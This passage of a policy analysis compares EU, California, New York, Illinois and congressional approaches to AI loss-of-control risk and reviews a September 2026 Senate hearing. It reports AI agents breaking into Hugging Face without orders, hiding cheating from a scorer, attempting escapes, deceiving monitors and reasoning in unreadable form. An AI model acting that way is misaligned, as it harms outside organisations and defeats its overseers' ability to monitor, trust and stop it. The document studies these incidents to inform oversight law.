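A developer can contest the compute-based presumption, but it has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Evidence that a very capable model behaves well would probably not be enough. That is right for misuse, because a criminal can exploit a well-behaved model. But for loss of control, it means using compute as a proxy for the model's tendencies, which compute doesn't measure.

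The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers behaviour in more detail. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists model capabilities and model propensities as separate sources of risk. The 14 capabilities include offensive hacking and evading human oversight. The 10 propensities include misalignment with human intent, "lawlessness" and colluding with other AI systems. A third list covers the model's surroundings, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. Bengio and colleagues later named capabilities, propensities and surroundings as conditions for loss of control.

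To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and they "may additionally incorporate" propensities. For four named risks, including loss of control, they cannot replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. A company could therefore base its loss-of-control tiers entirely on whether a model can copy itself to new servers, without stating how often the model is allowed to try.

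Propensities still matter elsewhere in the Code. Signatories have to run state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities or both, depending on the risk, and describe its propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office. As GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains, they must also describe how they intend the model to behave, which lets regulators compare its actual behaviour with what was intended. A material change in propensities is a reason to review the company's whole safety framework.

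Signatories also promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. A bad result in a behavioural test could therefore stop a company from releasing a model, or even from using it internally, but the Code doesn't set a threshold for how bad the result has to be.

### One definition of catastrophe in three states

California's SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes the new law as much narrower and light-touch, relying on transparency. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

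A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, because a model did one of the following:

- gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
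- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's weapons clause is about misuse, and its clause on evading control is about rogue AI. The clause on unsupervised crimes can cover either, because a person may order a crime and leave the agent to carry it out. But it may not cover hacking that people partly supervise. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Chinese operators chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, so a lawyer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight. A far more destructive version might then fall outside the definition, since the weapons clause doesn't mention hacking tools. The legislature passed SB 53 in the same month as the campaign, before Anthropic had reported it.

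SB 53 also excludes the risk from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This puts a version of uplift into law, with a search engine or a library as the baseline. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that rival models could find the same software flaws. That defence would not meet the terms of this exclusion, because other models don't count as the baseline.

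SB 53 requires a company's published framework to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model reaches them. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades the company's oversight. The law does not require a threshold for how models tend to behave. In its findings, the legislature refers to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and gives loss of control as an example, treating it as a result of what models can do.

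New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing, but the final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that a new state office will be able to write further rules under it. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds that it has the same exclusions as the other two states' laws.

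Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two laws requires one, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets auditors see unredacted documents and forbids developers from tying auditors' pay to the result.

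The auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework and whether its internal controls work. If the framework sets no limit on how often agents may exceed their instructions, the company could pass even if its agents do so often. Illinois could fix this by requiring frameworks to include such a limit.

### When deception counts as an incident

The state laws do respond to behaviour once something has gone wrong, by requiring developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: theft of model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation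 designed to elicit that behaviour.

The exclusion makes sense. Without it, researchers would have to report every successful test for scheming, and companies might run fewer of them.

The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. It caused no known injuries, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, so it would have to qualify as deception. The exclusion probably would not apply, because OpenAI designed the exercises to measure hacking skill, not to draw out deception. The agents hid some of their actions, mostly to fool an automated scorer they wrongly expected OpenAI to be running. A state official would have to decide whether deceiving an imagined scorer subverts a developer's monitoring, and whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

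If the same agents had broken into Hugging Face without hiding anything, the law would not have required a report under this definition. That is a serious gap in a law meant to warn governments about loss of control. Legislators could close it by adding to the definition any intrusion by an agent into another organisation's systems.

Reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. California gives developers 15 days after they discover one, and the engrossed Illinois bill allows 72 hours from when a developer has good reason to believe one has happened. New York also allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped because the company had not yet noticed the attack.

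Other duties might have drawn attention to the problem earlier. All three laws require a public report when a developer releases a model, but OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The agents first tried to escape on 8 May, 64 days before the intrusion, so the next summary could easily have arrived too late. A duty to report repeated escape attempts promptly would have suited the events of May better.

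### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed it up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as companies policing themselves. The accord applies to the companies that signed it and sets no compute or revenue threshold.

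The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

As written, the accord addresses behaviour more directly than the state laws do. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits companies to monitoring both the capabilities and the alignment of their models during training and deployment. The companies also promise that their models will not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".

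This clause fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, since OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack another company. It may also cover the misconfigured tests at Anthropic. Because it applies during training, a company cannot avoid it by keeping a model off the market. It is less clear whether the clause covers misuse, because it doesn't specify whose intentions count. The operators of GTG-1002 intended Claude to hack their targets, but Anthropic did not.

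The accord is hard to enforce because a company that breaks a promise faces no penalty, and "robust" controls could mean almost anything. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify" these steps into law. If Congress does so, it would be worth keeping the hacking clause and adding a definition of "unintended" and a duty to report violations.

### Three proposals in Congress

A bipartisan group of six House members proposed a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a position to oversee AI security.

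An audit can address either kind of risk, depending on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks only whether outsiders could steal a model's weights would learn little about what agents do during training. To prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, the auditor would also have to study agents' records, test how well the agents are isolated and check that someone has the authority to stop a run. In September, California passed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, which Congress might be able to use as a model.

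Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were still writing their bill in mid-September. Thune had said it would deal with "catastrophic risks", and Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts to verify and test models. Tests can produce evidence of what models can do or of what they tend to do, so the bill's effect on the risk of loss of control will depend on which tests it requires.

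Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic bill in early September. Common Dreams reports that it would pause the development of "advanced" AI and ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that they cited the Hugging Face intrusion. Casar spoke of "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled".

His phrase makes one claim about capability and another about behaviour. The intrusion supports both to some extent, since the agents needed skill to get into Hugging Face and did so without orders. A pause partly fits this evidence, because it would keep developers from building more skilled agents and so lower the chance that a future attack succeeds.

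But it is poorly targeted. The agents were not superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped them. A pause on development might also leave existing models in use, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the attackers. OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage by stopping the run after the 27 June alert. The intrusion is good evidence for rules on isolating, monitoring and stopping agents, but much weaker evidence for halting all advanced development. To justify a halt, Sanders and Casar would need to show that such rules cannot work, or that the next failure could be too large to risk.

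None of the three bills had become law by mid-September 2026. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Capability triggers as precaution

Under the matching rule, duties about loss of control should rest on evidence of what models tend to do, but the European and state laws impose those duties based on compute or capability. The best defence of this choice is that regulators need to know whom to regulate before anyone can say how a model will behave.

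SB 53 offers some support for using compute as a trigger. Each year, California's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the law's definitions. It must weigh whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on all three. A developer knows roughly how much it plans to use, and its chips and electricity bills give outsiders evidence of how much it used.

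A rate of misbehaviour is a poor trigger for legal duties. It can't be measured until the model exists, and it varies with the instructions and the test, as the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra showed. If good behaviour exempted a model from the law, its developer would have a strong reason to train it to pass the test. Some behaviour appears only when many agents work together for days, as happened at Hugging Face, and a regulator who waited for that evidence would act too late.

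A capability trigger also identifies the models whose misbehaviour would matter most, even if most of them turn out to behave well. The EU Code cites the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, including loss of control.

The strength of this argument depends on which duty the trigger imposes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten models pass a threshold and that two of them, nobody knows which, would each cause an incident costing $100 million. If testing costs $2 million per model and prevents half of the incidents, testing all ten costs $20 million and avoids $100 million in damage. If the duty were instead to withhold all ten, and each was worth $1 billion to its users, the rule would sacrifice $10 billion in value to avoid $200 million in damage. A possible catastrophe would change the second calculation, but the regulator would then need some evidence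 of how likely the catastrophe is.

Precaution justifies using capability or compute to trigger testing, record-keeping and incident reports, because these duties cost little compared with training a large model, but it is a much weaker argument for a ban.

### What compute thresholds miss

Critics can fairly object that making a model better behaved does not reduce its developer's legal duties. A developer might spend a year making its agents less likely to break rules, while a careless rival with the same compute and revenue has the same duties and can release its model sooner. The law would do more for safety if developers benefited from improving their models' behaviour.

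Thresholds can also miss weaker models that behave badly, since failure rates in *PropensityBench* were only weakly related to general ability. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power in California's threshold could send a blackmail threat, and its developer would have no duties under SB 53. Because of the revenue test, a new company with little income could also train a very large model without having to publish a safety framework. The legislature noted that smaller companies and models behind the frontier might become dangerous later and require new laws.

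Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews research on how developers can obtain frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists;
- reusing parts of other models;
- expanding an existing model;
- letting a model do more computation each time it answers.

California's definition partly accounts for later training by adding its compute to the original model's total, but it doesn't count the compute a trained model uses to produce answers. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training but might need only 10²⁴ if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. He concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own.

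A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier to contest, or consider capability as well.

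These objections are strongest when a threshold is the only test. Weaker models also matter less to laws about catastrophes than to laws about everyday damage, because a weak model is unlikely to cause $1 billion in losses. But many agents working together may do more than one agent can, so legislators should not assume that anything below a threshold is harmless. Ordinary liability may be a better remedy than a frontier AI law for a deleted customer database or a blackmail threat.

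### Using capability to select models and behaviour to set the duties

A law could use capability to decide which developers must test their models, and then use the results to decide what else they must do. It might work like this:

1. A developer plans a training run above the compute threshold. It has to keep records, monitor its agents and let qualified outsiders test the model's behaviour.
2. If agents repeatedly try to leave their test environment, the developer must isolate them more strictly and give a named person the authority to stop runs.
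3. If agents deceive the systems that monitor them, the developer must not release the model or use it on sensitive work until outsiders have checked a repair.
4. If the tests find nothing wrong, the developer avoids the extra duties but keeps the basic monitoring.

The basic monitoring has to stay because a clean result may only mean that the model recognised the test. A developer whose model behaves well still avoids the expensive measures.

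The EU Code already uses the Act's capability test to select models and then requires developers to assess the relevant risks. The Commission could complete this scheme by requiring loss-of-control tiers to include propensities, which the Code now makes optional. The three states could require developers to name in their frameworks the behaviours that would stop a training run or a release, as well as the capabilities that require safeguards.

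Developers who test more thoroughly find more problems and so take on more duties, which tempts them to test less. Outside testing reduces this temptation if the testers get enough time and access. The EU Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The Code also provides for outside evaluators to see the model's written reasoning and try a version with the fewest safeguards.

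Developers and regulators would also argue over what a test shows, as Leicht predicts for any rule based on scheming. These arguments should be easier to settle when a bad result leads to stricter isolation than when it leads to a product ban, because a mistake would harm the developer less. Regulators could give more weight to behaviour seen during ordinary training and use than to behaviour in scenarios written to elicit it.

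Models below the training-compute threshold need a separate trigger. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical incidents involving these models but doesn't require it. A duty to report serious unauthorised actions by any agent, whatever its training compute, would let regulators find the weak models responsible, without making every small developer run expensive tests.

Misuse safeguards should not depend on these behavioural results. The developer of a model that can help someone make a weapon would still need filters and account checks, even if the model's scores were perfect.

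## The September 2026 Senate hearing on rogue AI, claim by claim

Legislators writing duties like these often hear several kinds of evidence at a single hearing. On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, a Senate homeland security subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses discussed agents that had attacked a company without being told to, but also an intruder who used AI against a water utility, the pace of AI research, and gaps in hacking law.

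A reader can check a briefing of this kind in five steps:

1. **Name the kind of evidence.** It may be capability, propensity or safeguard evidence. A forecast or a legal argument is none of these.
2. **Name who would cause the harm.** This is either a person using the system or the system acting without orders.
3. **Write down any missing premise.** This is a statement that the argument needs but nobody has supported.
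4. **Ask which factor the proposed instrument changes.** The factors are the chances in the misuse and rogue-AI products.
5. **Say what finding would justify the instrument better.** A proposal can be wise even when the evidence offered for it is poor.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses' jobs. Chris Painter is president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research. Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, which protects industrial computer systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit.

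| Witness | Main claim | Evidence | Remedy | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter | Agents attacked a company unasked and tried to hide their cheating | Propensity | Public reports on capabilities, safeguards and incidents | Yes, though reports alone stop no attack |
| Hobbhahn | Models deceive people and recognise tests | Propensity | Embedded evaluators, monitoring, readable reasoning, better training science | Yes |
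| Hobbhahn | AI is speeding up AI research | Capability | The same | Only if oversight is falling behind |
| Kokotajlo | Outsiders have seen too little of these incidents | Limits on METR's investigation | Disclosure of incidents and of research spending | Yes |
| Kokotajlo | Companies may soon automate AI research and lose track of it | Forecast, with some propensity evidence | Less computing power for AI research | Only with further premises |
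| Ohm | Laws that require intent may fail when an agent attacks | Legal analysis | Strict liability; a right to sue | Yes for rogue AI, with a gap in coverage |
| Gaudette | AI helped an intruder find a water utility's control systems | Capability, in a case of misuse | Information sharing; a clear federal contact | Partly |

### Painter and the case for disclosure

Painter told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 700 joined the attack, which Painter called "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious effort to hide their cheating. This is evidence of what the agents tend to do, and they caused the harm without orders.

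By Painter's figures, 7% of the agents took part. In their own investigation, METR and Redwood had put the number launched in the tens of thousands, which would make the share much smaller. The two counts may cover different sets of runs, so anyone who gives a percentage in a briefing should also specify which agents it includes.

Painter also said that agents can now complete tasks that take human experts days. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports his warning that agents often do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The length of the tasks is evidence of what models can do, while the lack of detailed supervision concerns the chance that nobody stops a harmful action.

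He asked companies and the government to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Disclosure improves the estimate of every factor, so it suits all of his evidence. One company's disclosure can also lead another to find a problem, which strengthens the case for it. By August, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an unsigned article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, Anthropic had reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies.

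### Hobbhahn on scheming and faster research

In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) counts deception as scheming only if the model does it knowingly. Tests can show that a model gave a false report, but it is harder to establish that the model did so knowingly. His proposals don't depend on the answer, because a false report can cause harm either way.

Hobbhahn's main proposal is embedded evaluation, which LaCasse describes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* as giving independent researchers the access of an employee throughout a model's development. He also wants monitoring that can prevent harmful actions, written reasoning that people can read, and a science of training that makes results more predictable. Better evaluation and training can make a model less likely to act harmfully, and monitoring and readable reasoning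 can help stop it if it does.

The Hugging Face case is a good argument for embedding evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Apollo could benefit from a law requiring embedded evaluators, because it was preparing to become one. That is a reason to let developers and regulators choose among several evaluators, but it doesn't weaken the argument about timing.

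Companies had already promised outside evaluators this kind of access. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group warned that the promise may amount to little if evaluators lack resources or their findings don't affect decisions. The day after the hearing, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model subverting its developers:

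- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors would detect reasoning about it.

An evaluator could find any of these claims false. If evaluators in a trial programme found failures that company staff had missed, that would support a mandate more strongly than another staged example of deception would.

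Readable reasoning may be hard to require. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and he knew of no reliable way to monitor such reasoning. A law that only required companies to keep records of a model's reasoning could leave them with logs that nobody understands.

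In his published account of the testimony, Hobbhahn also gives figures on AI research. Asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The speed-up is evidence of capability, and the 26% measures how much work Anthropic delegates to Claude, but neither is evidence that Claude has become more likely to deceive anyone.

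These figures support stricter monitoring only if people's ability to catch misbehaviour is growing more slowly than the work they delegate. If Claude led 26 times as many tasks and misbehaved at the same rate per task, there would be 26 times as many incidents to catch. Anthropic could test whether reviewers are keeping up by planting errors in Claude's work and recording what share they find as the volume rises.

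### Kokotajlo's proposal to move computing power

In his spoken statement (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. He expects them to run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face, while people rely on AI-written explanations of what the agents are doing. This is a forecast about capability and how companies will use it.

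He combined the forecast with evidence from the Hugging Face attack of what models tend to do. The agents had apparently received some alignment training and got reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If so, those scores did not predict how they would behave in a group.

Kokotajlo expects such tests to become almost useless as evidence of how models will behave in new situations, because models increasingly recognise them. That is a problem for Hobbhahn's proposal if embedded evaluators mostly run more tests, but they could also read records of ordinary training and internal work, where there may be no test to recognise.

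His request for transparency follows from the limits that OpenAI placed on METR's investigation. LaCasse reports that he wants companies to disclose incident logs, information that helps predict capability gains, and how they divide computing power between AI development and research on alignment and control.

The proposal to limit computing power for AI research needs more evidence. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. Slower automation of this research would leave more time for safety research and for people to understand the systems they supervise. That might make agents less likely to act harmfully and people more likely to stop them if they do. But this assumes that automation would otherwise advance faster than safety work, and that companies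 would use the extra time well.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much such research will accelerate capabilities or pose severe risks. If pacing becomes necessary, they would first define thresholds for severe risk, then shift resources away from the riskiest research when a company crosses one. This fits the present evidence better than an immediate cut, but it requires someone to notice that a threshold has been crossed, and Kokotajlo doubts that people will.

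A fixed percentage would also become less restrictive as companies grow. If a company doubled its total computing power every year (an assumed rate), then in about two years and four months, 10% of the total would equal the amount it uses for research today.

Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, objected to pausing because China would not pause. Kokotajlo argued that slowing American companies would also slow China's progress, and Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on American advances would help more than either side's predictions about the Chinese government.

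### The water utility was a case of misuse

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into the computers of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the intruder used Claude to plan much of the intrusion and write the tools, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. The intruder then tried to reach the systems that run the physical equipment. Gaudette told the senators that the intruder tried thousands of password combinations but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

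The attack started with a person who intended it, so it is evidence of misuse, although the hearing's title was about rogue AI. Gaudette described the danger accurately when he said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on industrial systems but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry".

WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude independently recognised a system connected to the plant's controls as a potentially critical target. Dragos says the intruder had not previously aimed to attack such controls. Claude therefore had some influence on what the intruder attacked. But it was helping with a break-in that the intruder had already begun, and nothing in the case suggests that it would have approached the utility by itself. Researchers could collect relevant propensity evidence by measuring how often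 models suggest more dangerous targets than their users asked for.

Gaudette asked for updated laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal point of contact for operators under attack. These measures could lower an intruder's chance of success. They would also help against a rogue agent, because the same defenses, such as strong passwords, work against both.

In August, five federal agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on industrial controllers at American facilities, but many small utilities lack the staff to act on such warnings. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, the security executive John Watters describes utilities where one person handles everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. He wants direct funding and shared detection tools. The Monterrey case supports him, since a basic precaution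 stopped the attack. Dragos could show how much AI adds by comparing how quickly similar intruders reach control systems with and without it.

### Hawley, Ohm and who should pay

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced plans for an AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley says it would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

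At the hearing he put the principle more simply, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". That sounds like strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Recklessness is harder to prove, because it generally requires showing that someone knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test run continue, which would give a claim of recklessness some support. A tester who connected a machine to the internet by mistake would probably have been only negligent.

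Liability can apply to both kinds of harm. In the Monterrey case, the intruder is the obvious person to hold responsible, and Hawley's plan would make the developer liable only if its design was reckless. At Hugging Face, no outside user ordered the attack, so responsibility falls more naturally on the developer.

The cases also differ on intent, so the legal gap Ohm identified matters mainly for rogue AI. Criminal hacking laws often require proof that someone meant to break in. A prosecutor who found the Monterrey intruder would have little trouble proving that. But no person at OpenAI appears to have meant to attack Hugging Face, and it is unclear whether a court could treat an agent's written reasoning as intent.

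He thinks existing laws on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices may cover some of these cases, but he would prefer a clear statute to years of confusing court decisions. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring unauthorised access by OpenAI and its agents, rather than damages, and that OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

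Ohm suggested new legislation imposing strict liability when agents cause serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule might not cover the hearing's main example, the Hugging Face intrusion. The intrusion is not known to have injured anyone, and a platform for sharing AI models might not count as critical infrastructure. Ohm's other proposal would cover it better, because it would let victims sue developers and deployers under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack.

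The choice of standard affects which safeguards a developer buys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better isolation costs $5 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million incident from 10% to 4%. A developer that always had to pay for its incidents would buy it, because it prevents $12 million in expected damage. If victims could prove recklessness in only one case in four, the developer would avoid only $3 million in expected payouts and might decide not to buy it.

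But liability works only if the victim can find out who is responsible, which Hugging Face could not do until OpenAI came forward. A company facing a large claim might stay silent next time, which would defeat the openness Painter asked for. Congress should therefore combine liability with a duty to keep records and report incidents. The case for liability would be even stronger with evidence that developers skip affordable safeguards because other people bear the losses.

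It is also poorly suited to the largest risks, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its assets. According to Common Dreams, Hawley had mentioned the Hugging Face attack in a September letter to OpenAI, alongside three Anthropic researchers' estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. That estimate is expert opinion, and a lawsuit could not remedy extinction. At the hearing, Hawley said he was unsure about extinction and emphasised cyberattacks, which his bill is better suited to reduce.

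### The House caucus and the kill switch

Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a press release that cited the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic, then warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. A hostile reader could accuse the caucus of using rogue-AI incidents as evidence of the danger from criminals misusing AI.

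The press release's argument does not depend on that inference. The release says that the breakouts show why Congress should understand the risks better, and separately that the consequences of misuse and loss of control grow as models become more capable. A more capable model can do more damage in either case. The caucus's one-page summary adds an argument about misuse, that AI has reduced the technical skill needed for cyberattacks, and the Monterrey case supports it. The caucus's first plans, such as briefings from developers and independent experts, are sensible for both risks. If the caucus later cited the breakouts to justify identity checks, it would need to add that criminals could obtain similar agents and order them to attack.

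In its August article, the Office of Rep. Lieu says that models become better able to break free from controls as they grow more capable. The article supports the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced in the House. The act would require frontier companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models when a catastrophe is imminent.

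The events of May at OpenAI showed that the sentence is right if it is about the chance that an escape attempt succeeds. But a greater ability to escape leads to more escapes only if agents keep trying, and the Hugging Face case shows that some do. The article also mentions Anthropic's misconfigured tests, but the models in those tests already had internet access, so they are not evidence of a growing ability to escape.

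A kill switch makes it more likely that someone will stop an agent. For models that run on a company's own servers, it could also cut off a criminal's access, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 cut off everybody's. But OpenAI could already stop its agents in July and did not do so in time, so the law should also specify what must trigger a shutdown and who must order it. Drills that measured the time from an alert to a complete stop, and checked for agents still running elsewhere, would show how much companies need to improve.

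In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November elections, Wiblin saw signs that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting might have enough support in both parties to survive a presidential veto. He was less sure of this than of support for export controls. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

### Rewriting a briefing paragraph

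The following paragraph is invented, but it combines facts and proposals like those above:

> AI agents are already out of control. In July they hacked Hugging Face, and in Mexico AI attacked a city's water supply. Claude now leads a quarter of the research at the company that makes it. Congress should stop rogue AI by checking the identity of everyone who uses an advanced model and cutting the computing power that companies use for research.

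The paragraph leaves out the Mexican intruder and implies that the attack reached the water supply. It treats the amount of research Claude does as evidence of disobedience and proposes identity checks that would not have applied to OpenAI's internal tests. The cut in computing power might be justified, but the paragraph gives no reason to think it would make agents safer.

A sound version keeps the two risks apart and asks for less where the evidence is weaker:

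In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although no person had told them to. Two weeks earlier, staff had investigated an alert and let the test run continue. Congress should require developers to isolate agents during tests, report serious incidents, and name someone who must stop a run when agents go beyond their limits. In a case of human misuse, an intruder used Claude and GPT models against a Mexican water utility and tried and failed to reach its control systems. That case is a reason to improve detection of criminal accounts and help small utilities with basic security. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research. This is not evidence that it will disobey instructions, but it makes good supervision more important. Before limiting research computing, Congress should find out how much of this work people still check and how many mistakes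 they miss.
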